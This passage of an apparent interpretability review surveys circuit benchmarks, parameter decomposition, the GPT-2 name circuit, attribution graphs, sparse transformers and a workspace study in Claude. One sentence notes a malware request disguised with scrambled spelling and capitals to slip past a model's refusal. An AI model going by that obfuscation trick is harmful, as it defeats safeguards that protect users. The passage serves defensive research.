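| Gradient estimate, patching in contrasting inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, averaged over steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, averaged over steps between two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
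| Learn which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The gradient estimates approximate the effect of patching every connection without a separate run for each. Averaging the gradients over steps between two inputs did best overall on the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues see the clear gaps between methods, and between the good methods and random choice, as a sign of real progress in the field.

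Patching each connection separately produced the most faithful circuit in GPT-2 but ranked the known circuit's connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Gradient estimates based on averages scored second best on the known circuit but poorly on GPT-2. Someone who used the network with the known circuit to choose a method for GPT-2 would have rejected the most faithful one.

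One known network is not enough to tell which column is misleading. The columns also measure different things. A circuit can produce the right outputs, and so count as faithful, without containing the connections the network's builders intended, as we would expect from the many valid explanations of tiny XOR networks.

The second track, causal variable localisation, is about finding where a model stores a particular intermediate result. For example, a person carries a one when adding 17 and 25, but not when adding 30 and 47. If researchers have found the model's carry variable, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

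The most successful method overall here uses the proposed algorithm to learn suitable directions. On the easier science questions, it located the position of the right answer in Gemma 2 with 76% accuracy, averaged over layers. Selecting from the ordinary dimensions of the activations scored 63%, and selecting from sparse autoencoder features scored 54%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than ordinary dimensions for this purpose. Those two scores are fairly comparable because both methods used the same selection procedure. The most successful method has an advantage over both because it can fit its directions to the algorithm.

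The best result for the carry variable in any layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or the models may not add numbers by carrying a one. Nobody can tell which from the score, because the correct description of an ordinary language model's internal computation isn't known.

Later entrants improved on both tracks. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and discarding connections with unstable effects helped them find circuits, and non-linear maps made them substantially better at finding variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match any algorithm to a network. The hidden test examples offer some protection against this problem but do not remove it entirely, because such a map may also work on new examples of the same kind.

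### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Networks with known mechanisms have been especially important for testing parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first such method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), defined a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. But each component was as large as the whole network, and users had to guess in advance how many would be active at once.

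Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both requirements. Their method trains the pieces as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations (V_c) and writes to one direction in the output (U_c). A penalty on the squared difference keeps the sum close to the original weights.
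2. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict the causal importance g of each piece, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. It multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear.
4. It runs the altered network and penalises any difference between its output and the original output.
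5. It adds a penalty on the importance values, Σ|g|^p, so that training treats as few pieces as possible as necessary.

The random numbers in the third step make this stricter than deleting everything marked unimportant. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that only deleted them would mark both as unimportant. Random masks will often shrink one more than the other, which changes the output, so both must count as important. Producing many narrow copies of one mechanism also has little benefit under random masks, because partly active copies would disturb the output.

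One test used the toy model that packs five features into two dimensions. The correct answer is five pieces, one for each feature's arrow. Given 20 pieces, the new method found those five and shrank the other 15 almost to nothing. The five pieces matched the arrows' directions to three decimal places and had 99.3% of their length, against about 90% with the earlier method. When the team added a matrix that passed the two dimensions on unchanged, the new method correctly found two more pieces and the earlier method failed.

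A harder toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function, and treated the matrix leading out of them as a single mechanism made of 50 pieces. The earlier method had split that second matrix into about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which answer was right, but now think the earlier split was a mistake caused by a badly chosen setting. Their reasons are plausible, including the new answer's closer match to the original weights, but the right answer was not known before the test. In deeper versions of the network, results also depended on the random seed.

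In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) moved from toy models to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed the roughly 28 million weights outside the embeddings. Their main change was to supplement the random masks with adversarial ones, chosen by an optimiser to damage the output as much as possible. They also added a penalty on pieces that are important too often, partly because some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether their activation was positive or negative, much as a neuron can.

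The result has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 on average matter for any one token. When the team made between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed at 6,500–7,000 by a slightly different count, a kind of stability that activation dictionaries lack. In the team's comparison, transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate what a layer does to its input, used almost all the capacity they were given.

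The decomposition can also handle attention, which has been difficult for dictionaries. For example, one pair of pieces, spread over several attention heads, makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head that had it. As a proof of concept, the team also edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones remain:

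| What the team ran | Loss | Share of the model's training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last row comes closest to an explanation that a person would read, and it performs only as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this result covers the whole network at once, whereas the 10% figure for GPT-4 came from replacing activations at one layer. They also warn that the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained. The decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training goal, although the transcoders then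 did worse under conditions they had not been trained for.

The adversarial test was less encouraging. It measures how far the model's predictions move, with 0 meaning no change, when an optimiser chooses how to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. The change was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The pieces should be removable in any combination, but a long enough search finds combinations that change the predictions substantially. This may be because many tiny errors that normally cancel are adding up, as in the compact proofs. The team argues that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but how much is enough remains a matter of judgement.

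*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that adversarial masks seemed important for identifying which parts of a circuit matter, and that this casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods. The same post, in a narration by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the published evidence does not yet establish that. A model with 35 billion weights, like the one in Goodfire's neuron study, is over 1,000 times larger than the part the team decomposed. Another option is to train a network with most of its weights set to zero, so that the weights are easier to interpret from the start. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found a single short description for 12–31% of the weights in one such model.

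### From small known networks to large unknown ones

A method's failure on a known network is usually more informative than its success. If a method cannot recover five connections in a toy model, there is little reason to trust it on a large one, unless the toy is unrepresentative in some specific way. Success is weaker evidence because the people who build known networks choose mechanisms they can already describe, with independent features and a clear function for every weight. A large language model may contain mechanisms that nobody has thought to build.

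A larger collection of test networks would help only if it resembled the target. Suppose a method finds the right mechanism in all 20 known networks. At the 95% confidence level, its failure rate on new networks of the same sort could still be as high as 14% (since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%). The calculation gives no limit for a frontier model, which is not a random draw from that collection. Good performance did not carry over even between two ordinary models in the benchmark, GPT-2 and Qwen. Patching connections separately scored nearly perfectly on one and poorly on the other, with the same task and measure.

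## What case studies of single circuits have established

Most claims about particular mechanisms come from case studies, in which researchers choose one behaviour of one network and look for the circuit that produces it. A case study can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. Its value depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for and whether anyone has found the same circuit elsewhere.

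### Clock arithmetic in a small transformer

The most complete case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that learned this task. These networks show "grokking", which means they first memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to answer new problems correctly.

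The algorithm they learn turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which ends in the same place as 60°, or 2 o'clock. On a clock with p hours, the network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets how fast the hand turns. It combines two numbers with a standard identity:

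cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

A single hand barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With 113 hours and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. Adding the scores from another hand, with k = 40, raises the right answer to 2 and lowers its neighbours to 0.39, but a number three places away still scores 1.91. More hands reduce these near misses. The trained transformers used three to eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

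Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and activations and confirmed it by ablating particular waves. The structure also explained the sudden improvement on new examples. The rotation mechanism grows gradually while memorised answers still interfere with it, and performance jumps when training removes the memorising parts. The team describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) argues that fully understanding how transformers add this way remains difficult, especially in theory.

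Networks trained on modular addition do not always learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reviews work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms, and proposes one abstract algorithm that covers them all. Fourier transforms suit modular addition in particular, so *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical groups to test whether networks learn the same solutions.

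Multiplication on the same clock seemed much harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) expected exact circuit analysis to be challenging for operations other than addition, and instead measured how wave-like the weights were. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the choice of waves. It relabels each number by its discrete logarithm, the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number on the clock. On a 7-hour clock with base 3, the discrete logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, because 3² = 9 and 3³ = 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents 2 and 3, and 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. With this relabelling, the network's representation of numbers again consists of a few clean waves.

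A network may therefore look disorganised only because researchers are using the wrong coordinates. In this case they could find the right ones using number theory, but no comparable theory exists for most of what a language model does.

### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, moved from artificial tasks to ordinary language. They studied the name task that the MIB benchmark later adopted, in which GPT-2 Small, with its 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its formal name is indirect object identification, and one solution is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. The team found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this:

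| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to "went" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, uses these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
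| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name when researchers disable the ordinary name movers |

"Interpretability in the Wild" found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each step, it replaced what one head sends along one route with what that head would send if the sentence had three different names. If "Mary" then lost much of its lead over "John", the route mattered.

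In the full model, "Mary" leads "John" by an average of 3.56 on a logarithmic scale, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. Replacing the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages from three-name sentences reduced this lead by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's lead, differing by only 0.1, although it leaves out heads that affect the output.

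For this reason, the team also tested completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared how much each changed. The changes were similar when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the worst combination, they found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. So the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. The circuit also covers only attention heads, but the model can't do the task if researchers disable all the blocks of neurons after the first layer.

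The explanation still supported a useful prediction. If the model finds the right name by looking for repeats, repeating the right name, "Mary", should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model then preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it preferred "John" in 0.4% of cases. The team acknowledges that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

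### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested the name circuit with other reasonable procedures. Scores ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The median rose well above 100% when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, even though ablating connections matches the original hypothesis more closely. The seven earlier studies they compared had all used different procedures.

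A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the leads before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many individual sentences.

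Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes even the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply it. Replacing the output with an average from similar sentences preserves that information and tests only how the model chooses between names. On two small compiled networks, three automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of the known circuit. Miller and colleagues showed that all three found it perfectly once they used the same type of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it. Stating the procedure precisely would therefore settle part of the disagreement, but it would not remove the variation between prompts.

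Networks can also compensate for damage, so ablation can make a part look less important than it is. If a head normally adds 2 to the lead and other heads add an extra 1.5 when it is missing, removing it lowers the lead by only 0.5. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later heads across several models, though the repair was imperfect.

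### How an attribution graph works

A circuit for a task has to fit many similar prompts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that instead traces the model's response to one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the following procedure:

1. They train a replacement model, in which sparse features do the work of the original model's blocks of neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
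2. For the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, as "error nodes", and fix the attention heads' patterns at their original values.
3. They draw an edge between two features by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight that connects them. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 give an edge of 1.2.
4. They prune the graph to keep the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
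5. They group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".
6. They change these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests, which covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. After the second step, the replacement matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The interventions in the last step are therefore the main evidence that the graph describes the original model.

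When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, calculates 36 + 59, the graph shows several parallel paths. One uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Others estimate the approximate sum. Together they produce 95. When the team reversed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit of 95 but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the existence of separate paths but don't confirm every detail of how they work.

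Addition in language models somewhat resembles modular addition, because finding the last digit of a sum is addition on a 10-hour clock. Ameisen and colleagues also discuss Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers partly as waves with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. But some important features in Anthropic's graphs, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit that description. The small transformer's algorithm may be one component of how language models add, but it isn't a full account.

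### A satisfying answer for about a quarter of prompts

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The team chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying, so this doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. The study's explanations of nine behaviours show what the method can do when it works, and even these are partial.

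More systematic tests of the graphs had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the version that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

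The method's most serious gap, like that of dictionaries of activations, is that it doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. When a prompt describes visits to an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Haiku adds "Sally", but the graph shows only that information came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

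Error nodes can also hide the computation. In one test, a model refused a request for malware that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. This is worrying for safety because attackers are likely to rely on unusual inputs.

Another weakness is that people have to group the features by hand. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Each feature covered only some contexts, so a person had to decide which ones belonged together. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity may explain the output. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, and Haiku may hallucinate because something has wrongly turned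 those features off.

### Tracing attention and automating the labels

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the attention gap in July 2025. An attention head compares the position it is working on, called the query, with each earlier position, called a key. If features i with activations aᵢ describe the query and features j with activations bⱼ describe the key, the head's score for that pair of positions is:

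score = Σ aᵢbⱼMᵢⱼ + terms for constants and errors

Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly the head matches feature i with feature j. Researchers can list the largest products to see which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention of the other heads was held fixed. The team suspects that other heads were compensating, as in the name circuit.

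For the multiple-choice question, the method found heads that match a "correct answer" feature on the chosen option. Moving this feature to another option changed the answer. But error nodes still obscured how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. Extending the method to attention also had a drawback, because the team used a different kind of dictionary for these graphs and the steps through the blocks of neurons were no longer linear.

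Other work has tried to reduce the manual labour. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, computes and displays attribution graphs for models that have suitable transcoders. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human effort, and *ADAG* (2026) describes each group automatically from what activates it and how it affects the output.

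*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) took a simpler approach, using GPT-5 mini to sort descriptions of a graph's nodes into supernodes. These were as interpretable as human groupings, according to automated scores. But label scores for random networks have shown that a readable description may reveal little about what a network has learned, so the groups still need intervention tests. The paper treats circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses.

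### Training a network to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks easier to read during training instead of untangling them afterwards. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and it is harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

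"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance while the rest of the model was held at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling the circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

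The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A second circuit led to a more surprising prediction. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. A long nested list should therefore make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers used the circuit to predict a failure they had not yet observed, which is better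 evidence than a plausible diagram.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. Some concepts also remain spread over several nodes, especially in harder tasks.

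Gao and colleagues tried to learn about ordinary models by training sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the translated signals influence the ordinary model, but they don't show that it follows the same steps as the sparse circuit. They suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

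### Selection, effort and reuse

In most of these cases, researchers chose behaviours that looked explainable. Wang and colleagues picked the name task partly because a simple algorithm solves it. Gao and colleagues selected their three detailed circuits for apparent simplicity, and Ameisen and colleagues focused on cases where attention was not central. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the name task because it had "the right shape" for the study, with one-token answers and an existing literature for comparison. Such choices are reasonable for developing a method, but they leave open what share of a model's behaviour has a readable circuit. A random sample of predictions from ordinary text, with the standard for success fixed in advance, would be more informative.

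Explaining a circuit takes substantial effort even under favourable conditions. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of their three circuits, after pruning had already isolated the relevant parts. At that rate, 10,000 similarly simple behaviours would take one person about 40 years. Automation could reduce that time, but the best-known circuit, the name circuit, is becoming less useful for testing automated methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe it from memory, including the numbers of individual heads. An automated system could therefore appear to discover the circuit without analysing the model.

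Evidence of reuse is limited, and stronger for components than for whole circuits. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 Medium, a small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but some did not attend to the names as expected. In GPT-2 Small, the induction heads had a familiar attention pattern but a different function from the one researchers knew, so a label from one task may be misleading in another.

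The best example of reuse comes from Kamath and colleagues, who found one set of heads in Haiku that responds when the parts of a statement fit together and another that responds when they do not. These heads help check whether a banana is yellow, and they also appear to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23. If many components are this general, each case study would make the next easier, which is part of the argument for mapping recurring structure first. But two kinds of question are too few to show how general these heads are, and Kamath and colleagues do not yet know exactly what information the heads use to signal that a statement is right or wrong.

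## Large-scale structure and recurring motifs, and the case for studying them first

If reused components, such as the heads that check both bananas and sums, are common, researchers will not have to explain a large model one circuit at a time. Otherwise the task may be hopeless. Olah roughly estimated that Claude has at least 1.3 billion features. Reading their labels at one per second without a break would take 41 years, and the reader would still not know how the features work together.

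In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay on the field's long-term goals, Olah (2023) hopes for a level of organisation above features and circuits. He quotes an earlier comparison between circuits research and an anatomy that had examined only tiny veins. Anatomists also describe hearts and respiratory systems, and neural networks may have similarly large-scale structures. A database with millions of entries can still be understandable because the entries follow a scheme. Researchers originally turned to features because there are far too many possible activations to examine one by one. If there are also too many features, Olah wants to study larger units made of them. He calls these ideas extremely speculative. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, he wrote that superposition had become much more tractable, but that it was still unclear how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding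 of the whole model.

### Families, branches and induction heads

The clearest large-scale patterns come from vision models. InceptionV1 has many curve detectors that differ mainly in the curve orientation they respond to. When the image rotates, activity passes from one detector to the next, a property called equivariance. Olah describes similar families for scale and hue, and notes that the weights between families follow the same pattern as the neurons.

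This regularity makes a circuit much shorter to describe. Suppose ten line detectors feed ten curve detectors, both at evenly spaced angles around a circle. There are 100 weights to explain. But if each weight depends only on the angle between the line and the curve, then

weight(line i, curve j) = f(angle i − angle j)

and ten numbers are enough. With 100 detectors of each kind, the saving is from 10,000 numbers to 100.

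Language models have at least one similar family, made up of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 20 languages, that description would cover a million possible features. Researchers would still need to find out which of them the model has, and which of them also do something else. If 1% were exceptions, researchers would have 10,000 features to examine separately, and a safety team might care most about those.

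Branch specialisation is a larger-scale pattern in vision networks that split a stretch of layers into parallel branches that do not exchange information. Related neurons tend to gather in the same branch during training. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, one branch learned mostly colour filters and the other mostly black-and-white ones. Olah concedes that this specialisation requires an architecture with branches and breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition. He is more encouraged by a small experiment in which the weights of a network without branches implied a similar grouping, because neurons connected more strongly to related neurons than to unrelated ones. The layer could therefore be mapped from its connections alone.

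Superposition would hide such a map in a language model, because it works best when the overlapping features are unrelated. But if Goodfire is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers could now try to draw the map directly, grouping a language model's neurons by their connections alone and then checking whether the groups make sense.

The best-known motif in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Zoltan Kovács" appeared earlier and "Zoltan" has just appeared again, the head attends to the word after the first "Zoltan" and raises the probability of "Kovács". The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each word with the one before it, so the motif needs at least two layers.

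According to Olah, induction heads can also cause a visible bump in a model's loss curve during training. He thinks they probably also explain a lump in the original study of scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from quantities such as model size and training compute. The lump appears where the best model changes from one layer to two. This is the field's best example of a small mechanism that explains an irregularity in a large-scale law. But a motif does not always do the same job, as the induction heads in GPT-2 Small's name circuit showed.

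Cammarata's recursive generalization would be a motif of another kind, in how neurons acquire their meanings during training.

### The shapes that features form

Other patterns are geometric, such as the circle that represents the days of the week. This simple case raises the question of when several directions count as one feature with a shape. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah suggests looking at what lies between the known points. If the model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle is probably a single continuous feature. If nothing meaningful lies between them, seven separate features may describe the model just as well.

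He also warns that a neat picture can leave out the part that matters. Suppose a model places the 365 days of the year on a circle. Neighbouring days are then only about 1° apart, which makes them hard for later layers to distinguish. Adding a second circle in two further dimensions, with a tenth of the first circle's variance and 50 turns a year, would increase the separation to about 14°. A researcher who plotted only the two main dimensions would see a perfect circle that explains 91% of the variance, and would dismiss the second circle as noise even though it provides most of the separation between neighbouring days.

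A circle can also appear without the model using it for anything. Researchers usually find these shapes with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. If seven points represent the days of the week, the two main components are a sine and a cosine whenever days are more similar the closer they are in the week, so the plot is always a circle. Text alone could produce such similarities, since people write about Tuesdays and Wednesdays in much the same way.

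Interventions can show whether a model uses a structure found in its activations. Engels and his colleagues moved activations around the circles they had found in Mistral and Llama, and this changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This result is much better evidence than a plot of the circles that the models use them.

Clusters of similar features call for the same caution, because features split as dictionaries grow, as the base64 feature did.

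### A shared workspace in Claude

The most ambitious claim about large-scale structure comes from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) borrowed their hypothesis from global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's processes run separately and outside awareness, but a small selection of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. People can report this information and reason with it. The researchers looked for representations with the same role in Claude, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

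They began with the one property they could define precisely, that the model can put the information into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. For a thousand prompts, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same position and every later one. The result is a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over positions and prompts to get one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context.
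3. To read an activation h, they calculate W_U × norm(J_ℓ h), where norm rescales the numbers and W_U is the matrix with which the model itself turns its final layer into a score for each token.
4. They list the highest-scoring tokens, which are the words that the activation generally inclines the model to say, now or later.

An older tool, the logit lens, skips the first two steps and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones.

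The lens assigns every token a direction in each layer. An activation's "J-space component" is the closest approximation to it that can be made by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked best in layers that were earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, than the layers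 where swapping the answer worked best. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8", and that the swaps didn't work simply because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer.

The lens selects directions by their influence on the model's output, so changing them should change that output. A better test is whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. The team therefore derived a direction for each concept without the lens, split it into its J-space component and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

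| What the team swapped | Naming an item the model had chosen | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own direction for the concept | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming task counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and the two-step task if the predicted answer ranked first. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step task. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect depended on the model copying the concept back into the J-space.

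### What the model does without it

Workspace theory also predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages.

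In a second experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no character counts. When the model was asked how long a line was, the count appeared in its J-space, and replacing it with a different count changed the answer. The model had the count available both times, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

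The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. At the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

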